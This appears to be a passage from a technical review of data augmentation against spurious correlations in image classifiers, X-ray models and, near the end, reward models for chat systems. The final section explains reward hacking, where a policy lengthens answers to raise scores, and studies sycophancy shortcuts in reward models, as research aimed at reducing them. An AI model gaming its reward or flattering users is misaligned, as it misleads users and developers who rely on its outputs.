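The theorems concern excess risk, which is a model's expected squared error on new sources minus the error of the best possible linear model. They average over random draws of the training sources and assume unlimited examples from each one. When an augmentation redraws a feature, the new values have the same overall distribution as the old ones but no longer depend on the source. All three results contain the factor

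*K* = *τ*²*γ*²‖*β*<sub>use</sub>‖² / (1 + *γ*²)

**Theorem 1.** Without augmentation, if *D* is less than *p*:

excess risk ≥ *K*(1 − *D*/*p*)

Generic augmentation has the same bound, because with unlimited examples it produces the same model. The bound depends on the number of directions in which the training data show no variation between sources. If *D* sources vary in *p* dimensions, there are *p* − *D* such directions, and the learner gives them no weight. On average, they account for a fraction 1 − *D*/*p* of the squared length of the correct weights.

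**Theorem 2.** With targeted augmentation, if *γ*² is greater than 1, choose any *r* between 0 and 1 for which *D* > 2(*p*<sub>use</sub> + 2) log(4*Dp*<sub>use</sub>) / (1 − *r*)². Then:

excess risk ≤ *K*[1/*D* + 2(*p*<sub>use</sub> + 2) log(4*Dp*<sub>use</sub>) / (*D*(1 + *γ*²*r*)²)]

The logarithm is natural. A larger *r* gives a tighter bound but requires more sources. The total number of dimensions no longer appears, because the spurious ones don't help the learner and it has to estimate weights only for the useful ones.

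**Theorem 4.** With domain-invariant augmentation, for any number of sources:

excess risk = *K*

This model ignores context completely, so more sources can't improve its use of context.

This example has a variance ratio of 10, 5 useful dimensions, 500 spurious ones and 150 training sources. Without augmentation, the excess risk is at least 1 − 150/505, or about 0.70, in units of *K*. For targeted augmentation, log(4 × 150 × 5) is about 8.006, which multiplied by 2 × 7 gives 112.1. With *r* = 0.13, the theorem requires more than 112.1/0.87², or about 148.1 sources, so 150 is just enough. The bound is then 1/150 + 112.1/(150 × 2.3²), or about 0.15. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for 300 sources, with *r* = 0.36.

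| Training data | Excess risk with 150 sources | Excess risk with 300 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, or generic augmentation | At least 0.70 | At least 0.41 |
| Targeted augmentation | At most 0.15 | At most 0.02 |
| All context randomized | Exactly 1 | Exactly 1 |

Even the best model makes some error here because it has only noisy observations of the useful attributes, and one unit of *K* is ten times that error. The bound for targeted augmentation is also loose. For typical draws of 150 sources, the exact formula behind the theorem gives an excess below 0.01.

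The formula behind Theorem 1 implies that the excess risk without augmentation never exceeds *K* when the variance ratio is above 1, so with unlimited examples, randomizing all context never helps in this model. Theorem 1 alone doesn't prove that unedited data are better than data with all context randomized, because it gives only a minimum.

Generic augmentation can help when examples are scarce. Gao and colleagues simulated the same case with 100,000 examples in total and again with 5,000. Generic augmentation had no benefit in the larger simulation, as the theory predicts, but it reduced the error in the smaller one by stopping the model from memorizing individual examples by their noise. Randomizing all context did better than generic or no augmentation when there were few sources, but worse when there were many. Targeted augmentation greatly reduced the error in both simulations.

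### Animals, tumors and bird calls

Gao and colleagues then tested targeted augmentation on three real tasks, each with its own edit:

- **Wildlife cameras.** The training data came from 243 cameras. A program pasted each animal onto an empty picture from a camera that had recorded the same species, which changed the trees and rocks but roughly preserved the habitat.
- **Tumor slides.** Three hospitals supplied the training data. The program randomly changed the strength of the tissue stains, whose color varies between hospitals, and left the shapes of cells alone.
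- **Bird calls.** Nine microphones in Hawaii, the Amazon and the northeastern United States supplied the training data. The program pasted each call onto a recording from the same region, so the local insects remained plausible, and varied the signal to imitate different microphone settings.

The table shows results on new cameras, hospitals and microphones. Macro F1 is the average of the species' F1 scores, each of which combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds. Rare species therefore count as much as common ones.

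| Training | Wildlife cameras (macro F1) | Tumor slides (accuracy) | Bird calls (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2% | 65.2% | 27.8% |
| Best domain-invariance method | 30.3% | 73.6% | 29.4% |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3% | 75.3% | 31.8% |
| Pasting onto any background | 34.7% | not tested | 33.7% |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5% | 90.5% | 37.8% |

The difference between the last two rows shows how much keeping the habitat helps. On wildlife cameras, pasting onto any background gained 4.5 points over no augmentation, and restricting the choice of background added another 1.8. On bird calls, the same two steps added 5.9 and 4.1 points. Most of the gain came from varying the background, but in both cases the gain from the restriction was larger than the variation between runs.

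Pasting onto any background still beat every generic method, although the theorems suggest that randomizing all context should do badly. One reason may be that the training data were limited, as in the smaller simulation. Another possible reason is that the program edited pictures with a probability that the researchers tuned between 0.5 and 0.9. The unedited pictures kept their original habitats, so the model could still learn which animals live where.

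If only one camera has recorded a species, restricting backgrounds by species means that every new background comes from that camera, whose rocks still predict the label. Choosing backgrounds from the same country avoids this if the country has several cameras. Gao and colleagues tried this using approximate coordinates, which were available for about half the locations, and scored 36.7%, almost the same as with the species rule. They take this as evidence that the species rule preserves geographic habitat.

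The tumor result is the most striking, but it is weaker evidence for keeping useful context. Color partly separated tumors from healthy tissue at the three training hospitals, and randomizing it removed that shortcut. The experiment never removed the stage-related cell features while holding everything else fixed, so the 15-point lead over generic augmentation mainly shows the benefit of identifying the right nuisance feature. That lead was also measured at only one test hospital.

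Targeted augmentation also raised accuracy at familiar sources, so part of its advantage could reflect a better model overall. Earlier research on the wildlife cameras had found that scores at new cameras rise linearly with scores at familiar ones. Generic augmentation moved models along this line, while targeted augmentation raised scores at new cameras above it.

The gains were smaller for CLIP, a large OpenAI model pretrained on images and text from the internet. Targeted augmentation during fine-tuning raised its score from 43.5% to 45.5% on wildlife camera images and from 96.0% to 97.1% on tumor slides. Even without augmentation, CLIP did better than the smaller networks did with it. Qu and Xie (2024) found a similar improvement for CLIP on the wildlife images in *Connect Later*, from 42.8% to 44.2%. Pretraining seems to provide much of the same benefit as targeted augmentation, though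 augmentation still removed more than a quarter of CLIP's errors on the slides.

### Good on average or safe in the worst case

The theorems assume that new sources come from the same population as the training sources. A new camera may be in an unfamiliar place, but elephants still live in savannas, not in Guatemalan forests. Under this assumption, a model should use habitat because doing so reduces its average error. Much work on invariance instead tries to protect a model against the worst possible change, even one that reverses the link between habitat and species.

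In the dataset of blurred cows and camels, a model that follows the background whenever it conflicts with shape is right 95% of the time at a new source where backgrounds match animals as often as in training, but only 5% of the time at a source where the match is reversed. A model that uses only shape is right 90% of the time at both. Using the background gives better average accuracy as long as fewer than about 1 in 18 new sources reverse the match.

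Gao and colleagues consider such reversals unlikely for wild animals in their natural habitats. Their experiments support this choice for ordinary new cameras, but the tests included no deliberate reversal, so they can't show how the models would behave if animals moved to unfamiliar habitats.

Other researchers still pursue invariance on the same data. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses both the wildlife and tumor datasets, and lists background vegetation, lighting and sensors among the differences between cameras that a model must overcome. Vegetation is also one of the clearest signs of habitat, so this approach tries to discard information that the other keeps.

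### Designing an augmentation from unlabeled data

Someone still has to decide which context is useful. For tumor slides, this takes knowledge of how laboratories stain tissue. Qu and Xie offer a more systematic way to design the edit when developers have unlabeled examples from the new source:

1. Choose a feature whose values differ between the labeled data and the new source.
2. Estimate how that feature is distributed in the new source.
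3. Write a program that can change an example to have any given value of the feature.
4. For each training example, draw a new value and apply the program.

One task was to classify astronomical objects, such as supernovas, from changes in brightness. Experts can label only nearby, bright objects, but most objects a telescope records are distant and faint. The randomized feature is redshift, the stretching of light that generally increases with distance. For an object with a redshift of 0.2, the program draws a new value between 0.19 and 0.8. It then rescales the times and wavelengths of the observations and adjusts the brightness to match. Limiting how far the new value can be from the old one avoids unrealistic changes.

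Qu and Xie combined targeted augmentation with pretraining on unlabeled data. The table shows performance on new sources, again measured by macro F1 for the wildlife cameras and accuracy for the other two tasks.

| Training | Wildlife cameras | Tumor slides | Astronomical objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.4% | 65.2% | 61.3% |
| Pretraining | 31.2% | 91.4% | 67.8% |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.1% | 90.5% | 67.5% |
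| Both | 36.9% | 94.9% | 79.9% |

On the tumor slides, pretraining did about as well as the color changes, even though nobody had to specify that color was a nuisance. Pretraining barely helped on the wildlife camera pictures, but that network had pretrained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while the one for the slides had pretrained on unlabeled slides. Pretraining on unlabeled wildlife camera pictures might have helped more.

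The recipe doesn't determine whether a feature is useful or spurious. Habitat also differs between old and new cameras, so the first step could select habitat as easily as image resolution. Qu and Xie leave it to future work to learn the feature and the transformation from data.

### Mixing frequencies instead of naming features

*Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same edit for every dataset. The edit starts with a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Earlier work found that amplitude mostly reflects low-level appearance, while phase preserves much of the structure that makes objects recognizable.

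The program mixes the amplitudes of a training image and an image from another source in part of the spectrum, while keeping the training image's phase. Separately, it blends the pixels of the two images. The final image is a weighted mixture of both results and keeps the training image's label. The researchers applied this edit while fine-tuning pretrained networks.

| Edit during fine-tuning | Wildlife cameras | Tumor slides | Bird calls | Galaxy images |
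|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 91.4% | 30.1% | 49.5% |
| Pixels only | 29.1% | 69.8% | 32.4% | 50.5% |
| Frequencies only | 34.2% | 95.3% | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| Both | 36.3% | 96.3% | 38.3% | 62.3% |

The combined edit worked well on all four tasks, which is encouraging for developers who don't know how their sources differ. Wang and colleagues also say it outperforms augmentations designed for a particular dataset. It did on the tumor slides, where the best earlier result was 94.9%, but on wildlife cameras it scored 36.3%, slightly below the 36.5% and 36.9% from hand-designed pasting. For the galaxies, the program mixed training images with unlabeled test images, so it used information about how the new telescope's images look.

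It isn't clear whether this edit preserves useful context. Wang and colleagues say in one passage that mixing amplitudes preserves it, but in a figure caption they describe their full method as varying it. The results also depend on two mixing ratios that developers have to tune, because too much mixing damages the object and too little leaves the spurious context intact.

To explain the gains, Wang and colleagues measured how often a classifier confused examples from different sources. They divided the error rate for examples with the same label by the error rate for examples with different labels. A high ratio means an augmentation makes sources look alike without making labels look alike. On wildlife cameras, the ratio was 0.33 without augmentation, 4.03 with pasting and 4.16 with their method.

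Choosing augmentations automatically by this ratio can fail, as the tumor slides show. There the ratio was 7.50 without augmentation, 7.25 with color changes and 1.59 with RandAugment, a generic method that applies random image transformations. Developers who chose the highest ratio would have used no augmentation, even though color changes raised accuracy by 25 points and RandAugment by 10 in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Some of the error rates behind these ratios were below half a percent, so small measurement errors could also change the ratios considerably.

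Other methods learn more of the edit from data. *D-GAP* (2025) also works with frequencies and pixels, guided by the model's gradients. Gradients show which features affect a model's output, but a model may be equally sensitive to a habitat and to a rock. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns how images change between sources, then trains a classifier to make the same prediction before and after that change. On the tumor slides, the learned transformation worked better than standard augmentations. But Gao and colleagues group this approach with those that modify everything that differs between sources, including useful context.

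They suggest that future methods could infer the useful context from the training sources. With 243 cameras, developers could test whether a background feature still predicts the species at cameras held out of training. Three hospitals would provide much less evidence, because a feature can easily agree with the label at all three by chance.

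## Generating images of rare groups and counterfactual images

Cutting and pasting can only combine animals and backgrounds that someone has already photographed. A generative model learns from many images how to produce new ones, so it can add pictures to groups that have few or none. Developers sample a new picture from a description, such as a cow on sand, which can add animals that were never in the dataset. They also edit existing pictures to change a single factor, for example by moving a cow from grass to sand while keeping its pose and markings.

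Either way, the generator can reproduce the bias it is meant to remove. It learns which features occur together and uses these patterns to fill in details that a request doesn't specify. Suppose developers train one on the invented dataset with two cues, then request 3,600 cows on sand and 3,600 camels on grass without mentioning the time of day. The background no longer predicts the animal, but about 95% of the new cows will be in daylight, like the originals, so the time of day predicts the animal as well as before.

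An edit can go wrong for the same reason. If nearly all the camels in the training images stood on sand, a model told to turn a cow into a camel may also turn the grass into sand, which produces another image from an already common group. Similarly, the context-guessing editor assumes the most likely circumstances.

### Composing pictures and translating between groups

One response is to build the independence into the generator. In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger use one network to produce the object's outline as a mask *m*, another for its texture *f* and a third for the background *b*. They combine the three pixel by pixel:

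picture = *m* × *f* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

Each network receives its own class label, so developers can draw the three labels independently and get a cow's outline with a camel's coat on a beach. Nobody has to label the background of any training picture, but the designers must assume that a picture divides into these three parts and decide which of them is core. Their baseline was training on the original pictures. Time of day would be hard to handle this way because it affects all three parts at once.

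CAMEL, a method from *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020), instead translates pictures between groups of the same class. One translator learns to turn cows on grass into cows on sand, and another does the reverse. The classifier then learns to give the same prediction for a picture and its translations. CAMEL requires group labels, as does group DRO, one of the baselines in the paper. The translators can also pick up other traits that are common in the rare group. If most of the 200 cows on sand belong to a small coastal breed, the translator may shrink every cow it moves to sand.

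### Edits from written descriptions

Text-to-image models allow developers to describe the change in words. Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, automated the descriptions as well. Their method, ALIA, has four steps:

1. A captioning model describes the training images.
2. GPT-4 summarizes a sample of the captions into a list of settings that don't mention the class, such as "on rocks".
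3. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, edits the training images to match each setting.
4. Two filters remove failed edits, and the rest join the training set.

Information about spurious features comes from captions and prompts, so this approach doesn't require group labels. But GPT-4 can list only features that appear in the captions, and automatically generated captions may omit a watermark or a scanner's color cast.

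The filters could also cause a problem when the data are strongly biased. As Dunlap and colleagues describe them, the first uses CLIP to catch obvious failures. The second discards edits that a classifier trained on the original data labels confidently, since these are probably either barely changed or no longer of the right class. A classifier that relies on the background would confidently label a cow on sand as a camel, so the second filter would discard the kind of picture that the dataset lacks.

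According to *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024), ALIA's class-balanced accuracy on Waterbirds was 7% higher than that of other augmentation methods. The evidence for ALIA is weaker on ordinary fine-grained classification. Dunlap and colleagues later reported on their code page a bug in how their program saved models. In the reruns, traditional augmentations did better than ALIA on CUB, a dataset of bird species.

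ALIA also does not use the classifier's errors. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) calls it an open-loop method because it does not refine the prompts after generating the images. The paper's method adds feedback from the classifier and, according to the paper, outperforms ALIA with fewer images.

### "Synthetic or real" as a new shortcut

Suppose a generator's images are perfect except for a faint trace that a network can detect. Developers use it to add 3,600 images of cows on sand and 3,600 of camels on grass to the original dataset, so that all four groups are the same size.

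| Pictures | Cows on grass | Camels on grass | Cows on sand | Camels on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3,800 | 200 | 200 | 3,800 |
| Synthetic | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 |
| All | 3,800 | 3,800 | 3,800 | 3,800 |

The background alone no longer predicts the animal, but the background and the trace together predict it well. Grass indicates a cow in a real picture and a camel in a synthetic one. This rule classifies 14,800 of the 15,200 pictures (97.4%) correctly without using the animal's shape. On real photographs, it is the same as the old background rule, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

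Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove in *From Fake to Real* that adding synthetic images to a biased dataset can't prevent this, because the real images keep their original correlation. Suppose developers instead add 1,800 synthetic images to each group. The synthetic images then contain no correlation, but the background still matches the animal in 95% of the real images.

The theorem shows only that the shortcut is available. Whether a network will use it depends on its ability to recognize synthetic images. Qraitem and colleagues cite research showing that diffusion models leave fingerprints that recognition models could detect.

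Developers could treat the source as a second nuisance feature and balance the groups again. This doubles the number of groups, which makes training harder. Balancing is impossible in the table above because there are no synthetic images of cows on grass to upweight.

*From Fake to Real* solves this by keeping the two sources apart. The network trains first on synthetic images alone, with equal numbers in every group, and then on the real images. Each stage uses only one source, so the source carries no information about the label. The second stage can bring the original shortcut back, so the researchers also combine it with resampling, group DRO or last-layer retraining.

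Someone still has to name both the class and the nuisance feature, because the prompts follow the template "A photo of {bias} {class}".

Qraitem and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of faces and one of animals, with between 90% and 99.9% of each class following the shortcut. They compared it with training without synthetic images and with the two ways of mixing them in. Every method that used synthetic images used the same number. With ordinary training in the second stage, separating the sources matched or beat mixing them on every dataset and at every level of bias. Separation was more than 10% better when the task was to recognize gender and 95% of the faces followed an age shortcut. On both face datasets, mixing became much less effective as the bias grew, while the two-stage method remained stable. These results fit the explanation that networks trained on the mixture use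 the source, although the comparison doesn't measure that directly.

### Edits that flip the classifier's answer

The methods so far require someone to describe the nuisance feature, or hope that a captioning model mentions it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation finds it by asking what would change the classifier's answer. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a loop that starts with a trained classifier:

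1. For each training image, a generator makes a small edit that changes the classifier's answer.
2. A teacher compares the two images and judges whether the core feature really changed.
3. If it did, the edit is a true counterfactual. If it didn't, the edit is a false counterfactual, and it joins the training data with the original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged dataset, and the loop can repeat.

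Suppose the classifier relies on the background, and the generator starts from an image of a cow on grass. Changing the grass to sand is enough to change the classifier's answer to "camel". The teacher labels the new image "cow" because the animal is still a cow, and the image is added to the training data with that label. The teacher only needs to recognize a cow and doesn't have to identify the background as the problem.

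In the paper's text, the method also adds true counterfactuals to the training data, with their new label, but the paper's formal algorithm adds only the false ones. The 2026 versions of the method discard the true ones.

Bender and colleagues decide when to stop the loop by measuring the share of edits to validation images that the teacher accepts as true counterfactuals. A classifier that relies on the core feature should produce mostly true counterfactuals. They don't use validation accuracy because it is misleading when the validation images contain the same shortcut.

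They tested the method on five datasets. The first has squares of varying brightness on backgrounds of varying brightness. Two use photographs of celebrities, and one uses the tumor slides. The fifth contains 1,507 microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries, used in testing chemicals for toxicity. The layers of cells around a follicle determine its stage. More mature follicles are usually larger, but in about 18% of the images size suggests the wrong stage.

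The table shows average group accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies on the four groups and can hide low accuracy on one of them. RR-ClArC penalizes a network for responding to a known artifact.

| Task | Shortcut | Original model | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
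| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumor | Hospital | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of follicle | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Counterfactual distillation performed best on four datasets, though it beat last-layer retraining by only 1.6 points on the blond-hair task. Random diffusion-model edits without feedback raised accuracy by 4 points on the squares task and 12 on the smiling task, and had no effect on the other three. Most of counterfactual distillation's gain must therefore come from choosing the edits and checking their labels.

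Bender and colleagues say their method was at a disadvantage because the baselines had perfect group labels. But the teacher in these experiments was a classifier trained on data without the artificial shortcut, and a team that had such a classifier could use it directly. The results show that the loop can transfer knowledge from a reliable teacher, but they are weaker evidence of what it would achieve with the teachers that developers actually have. On the squares, with a weaker correlation, a human teacher and a program with masks of the core features also improved the model. With a teacher that answered at random, the model did no better than guessing.

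The choice of generator matters as much as the choice of teacher. With SCE, the generator used above, the tumor classifier improved from 55.3% to 78.7%. Of three alternatives, one left it at 55.3% and the others lowered it to 50.8% and 48.4%. Some generators fail to find an edit, and others change the classifier's prediction by altering pixels in ways a person wouldn't notice.

False counterfactuals can also create the "synthetic or real" shortcut. In the cow example, every synthetic picture with sand would show a cow. The gains on balanced test sets suggest that the retrained classifiers mostly didn't rely on this shortcut, but keeping real and synthetic images in separate stages might improve the method.

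### Faster edits

SCE adjusts each image through many rounds of gradient calculations and takes about 50 seconds per edit. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, replaced this search with a single step. A frozen pretrained model such as CLIP turns the picture into a vector *z*, and a dictionary supplies directions in that vector space, ideally one for each factor, such as hair color. An edit changes the picture's position along one direction *v* from *c* to *c*′:

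*z*′ = *z* + (*c*′ − *c*)*v*

A diffusion decoder then turns *z*′ back into an image, using a stored code for details such as pose and layout. The method produced 64 edits per second on the squares and 12 on faces.

The first version either moved each factor to its mirror image or moved it far enough to reverse the classifier's score, which could produce unnatural images. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) limited each move to the range found in real validation images. They measured improvement as gain, the percentage of the original model's error that the correction removes.

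| Dataset | Gain with SCE | Gain with the faster method | Edits per second, SCE | Edits per second, faster method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 90.6% | 77.0% | 0.02 | 47.8 |
| Blond hair | 23.4% | 35.5% | 0.02 | 14.3 |
| Tumor slides | 22.2% | 35.0% | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The faster method was worse on the squares and better on the faces. The tumor result is less certain, because SCE was too slow to run more than once and the faster method's results varied by 10 points between runs. Its speed there was also much lower.

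Because each edit follows a known direction, a teacher can judge a whole direction at once from a page of examples. On the squares data, this worked as well as having a classifier judge every edit. On the blond hair task, gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, because judging a direction that mixes several factors as a whole gives many edits the wrong label.

The researchers also used the method to search for unknown shortcuts in a classifier of freight and passenger cars. They ranked the 6,144 directions in a public dictionary by how often an edit using each one changed the classifier's answer. A direction for a view down an empty railway track ranked near the top, and the classifier labeled such a picture a freight car. After the first author marked this direction as spurious, correction raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. But the classifier had misclassified only one of the 28 freight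 cars with tracks, and correcting that one picture would add 0.9 points by itself, so the finding about tracks is more convincing than the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that many of these edits recomposed the whole scene instead of changing only the tracks.

### Sampling against editing in chest X-rays

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, directly compared the two uses of a generator. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in images from a collection of 187,000 chest X-rays. They selected the training images to make sex a shortcut. At a bias of 95%, for example, 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women had the disease.

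The generator was trained on the same biased images. One generated image was then added for each real training image, with the proportions of disease by sex reversed so that sex no longer predicted disease in the combined data. The generated images were either new samples or edits of real X-rays.

The researchers also compared three rules for what else should change when the generator changes the disease status. The first keeps every other variable fixed. The second draws new values for related variables, such as age, to suit the new disease status. The third follows a causal diagram in which age affects the disease and both affect lung volume, so adding the disease shrinks the lungs but does not change age. The researchers supplied the diagram and labels for sex, disease, age and lung volume, although in some experiments they hid most of the labels.

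The table uses the causal rule and shows the area under the curve (AUC) on unbiased test images. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a healthy one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Images with labels | Bias | No augmentation | Sampling | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% (none) | 91.4% | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| All | 80% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
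| All | 90% | 85.1% | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| All | 95% | 81.8% | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| All | 100% | 50.3% | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| 1% | 50% (none) | 78.3% | 87.2% | 83.7% |
| 1% | 95% | 72.8% | 76.2% | 74.7% |
| Average of all 21 settings | | 78.9% | 82.3% | 81.7% |

With all labels available, a bias of 95% lowered the classifier's performance by 9.6 points, and editing recovered only 2.5. The "synthetic or real" shortcut may be one reason, because sex and image source together still predict the disease 95% of the time: real men are mostly healthy and generated men are mostly ill.

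Neither method helped much at a bias of 100%. The generator's training data included no men with the disease and no healthy women, so the generator had no basis for separating the signs of disease from those of sex. Counterfactual distillation still worked at this level of bias on the squares and the smiling faces, because its teacher had information from outside the biased data.

The largest gain in the table, from 78.3% to 87.2%, came in an experiment with no sex shortcut to remove, where only 1% of the images had labels. The generator had probably learned from the unlabeled images too, so much of the average improvement may come from making better use of them.

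Editing usually did slightly better than sampling when all the labels were available, and sampling did better when few were. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between realism and variety. Edits start from real X-rays and look more realistic, but a few labeled images yield only a limited range of edits.

The rule that redraws related variables can strengthen a bias that nobody was trying to fix. Patients with effusion were older on average than those without it (63.1 years against 58.7), so the generator made its diseased patients older and its healthy ones younger, which exaggerated the link with age. On X-rays from another collection, the classifier's AUC differed by 8.7 points between the best and worst age groups without augmentation. Sampling reduced this gap to 7.0 points with the redrawing rule and 5.2 with the causal rule. However, the causal rule depends on a correct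 diagram. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers reversed the diagram's arrows in a test with colored digits.

### Do generated images beat rebalancing?

The X-ray study doesn't show whether synthetic images work better than repeating existing X-rays of healthy women and of men with the disease in the training data, because its only baseline without synthetic images was the biased data itself. Repeating those X-rays would have taken almost no effort and might have worked as well.

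In studies that compared generated images with last-layer retraining, generated images did better mainly when the rare groups were tiny. Four of the five tests of counterfactual distillation used a training set of 1,000 images with a correlation of 0.96 between label and shortcut. If the label and shortcut are each evenly split, they disagree in 2% of the images, or about 20. Last-layer retraining improved with more data but still did worse.

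Counterfactual distillation's lead over last-layer retraining was smaller with a stronger starting model. On the tumor slides, it led by 6.8 points with a small network trained from scratch, but by 1.6 points (75.2% against 73.6%) with a linear classifier on top of UNI, a model pretrained on tissue images.

Qraitem and colleagues report that pretraining on balanced synthetic images significantly improved performance whichever method they then used on the real images, including resampling. This is good evidence that the synthetic images add something that repeating rare photographs does not.

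Real photographs of the rare groups may still be better than either. In the Waterbirds test of ALIA, adding real photographs gave higher overall accuracy than adding edited ones, although Dunlap and colleagues reduced the dataset in a way that exaggerates the benefit of real data.

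## Counterfactual data for language-model fine-tuning and reward models

Preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt people prefer, and they can also contain spurious correlations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chat models, a reward model learns from these data to score answers. Further training then adjusts the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly. If the scores depend partly on length, the policy can raise them by writing longer answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

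Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

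Preference data record which answer people chose, but not why. People may choose a longer answer because it covers more, and the reward model can then learn to reward length itself. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 700,000 preference pairs, and the preferred answer was the longer one in about 60% of them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of several open reward models. When only one answer contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A confident tone or agreement with the user can become a shortcut in the same way if raters tend to favor it.

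### When the better answer is always longer

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two features, quality and length. In every training pair, the preferred answer is one unit better and one unit longer. The difference in scores is then the sum of the two weights, so any weights with the same sum fit the data equally well.

| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Probability of the recorded choices | Probability of choosing an answer one unit better but one unit shorter | Loss on a tied pair |
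|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% | 0.95 |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% | 1.55 |

The last column refers to a new pair, labelled "tie", of equally good answers, one of which is one unit longer. If Δ is the difference in their scores, the loss is −½[log *σ*(Δ) + log *σ*(−Δ)], where *σ* is the logistic function. Δ equals the weight on length, so the loss is lowest when that weight is zero. The model can still fit the original pairs by raising the weight on quality.

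A pair that differs only in quality has a weaker effect. Length is the same in both answers, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards, and the pair does not directly change the length weight. The pair only makes length less necessary by increasing the weight on quality. Label-flipping edits to film reviews work differently because the unchanged words appear with both labels and lose their predictive value.

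Liu and colleagues prove that when a feature such as length is perfectly correlated with quality, standard training can't always determine whether the feature itself affects people's choices. Real correlations are weaker, so some preference pairs contradict them, but these pairs are a minority.

### Adding the bias to the worse answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual pairs both to measure shortcuts and to reduce them. They studied length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). To measure each one, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. The two rewritten answers form the test pair. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgments per pair.

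Four open reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons on average, and in more than half of those involving vagueness or jargon. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) but positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

To correct this, the researchers selected training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the preference unchanged. Fine-tuning on these pairs lowered average disagreement with people to 32.5%. It also cut the average gap between how often people and models chose the answer with the added feature from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank the better of two answers higher, hardly changed.

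| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

The two increases are small for a test with 100 pairs per feature, but the design could produce them. In the two-feature example, an edited pair with a longer losing answer pushes the length weight down, whatever its current value. For a given weight on quality, the best length weight becomes negative once the edited pairs outnumber the originals. A tied pair can't overcorrect this way, because it pulls the length weight towards zero whether that weight is positive or negative.

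Compared with people, the reward models chose answers with lists about as often before the correction, and sycophantic answers less often. People seem to find lists useful, so penalizing lists moved the models away from human judgment. Deciding which features are nuisances is as hard for reward models as it was for animal habitats.

The training pairs may also contain a new cue, because GPT-4o rewrote only the losing answers. A reward model could learn to give low scores to text in GPT-4o's style. The test wouldn't reveal this, since both answers in each test pair are rewrites. The researchers did mix in ordinary conversations to limit such side effects.

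### Recombining prompts and answers

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, avoid both rewriting and naming the nuisance feature. Their method, RRM (robust reward model), takes the two answers to a prompt and adds four answers from two other randomly chosen prompts. It then labels new pairs by two rules:

- An answer written for the prompt beats an answer written for another prompt, even if the first was originally the rejected one.
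- Two answers written for other prompts tie.

Each original pair produces eight new pairs of the first kind and six of the second. In pairs of the first kind, before filtering, every answer wins four times at its own prompt and loses four times at other prompts. A property of the answer alone, such as length or bold type, therefore can't predict the winner in these pairs. If the longer answer wins in 60% of the original pairs, it wins in about 51% of the original pairs and pairs of the first kind combined.

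The researchers kept only new pairs that a standard reward model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence, which brought the training set to 2.4 million examples. The table shows the effect on RewardBench accuracy for a model built on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google language model.

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
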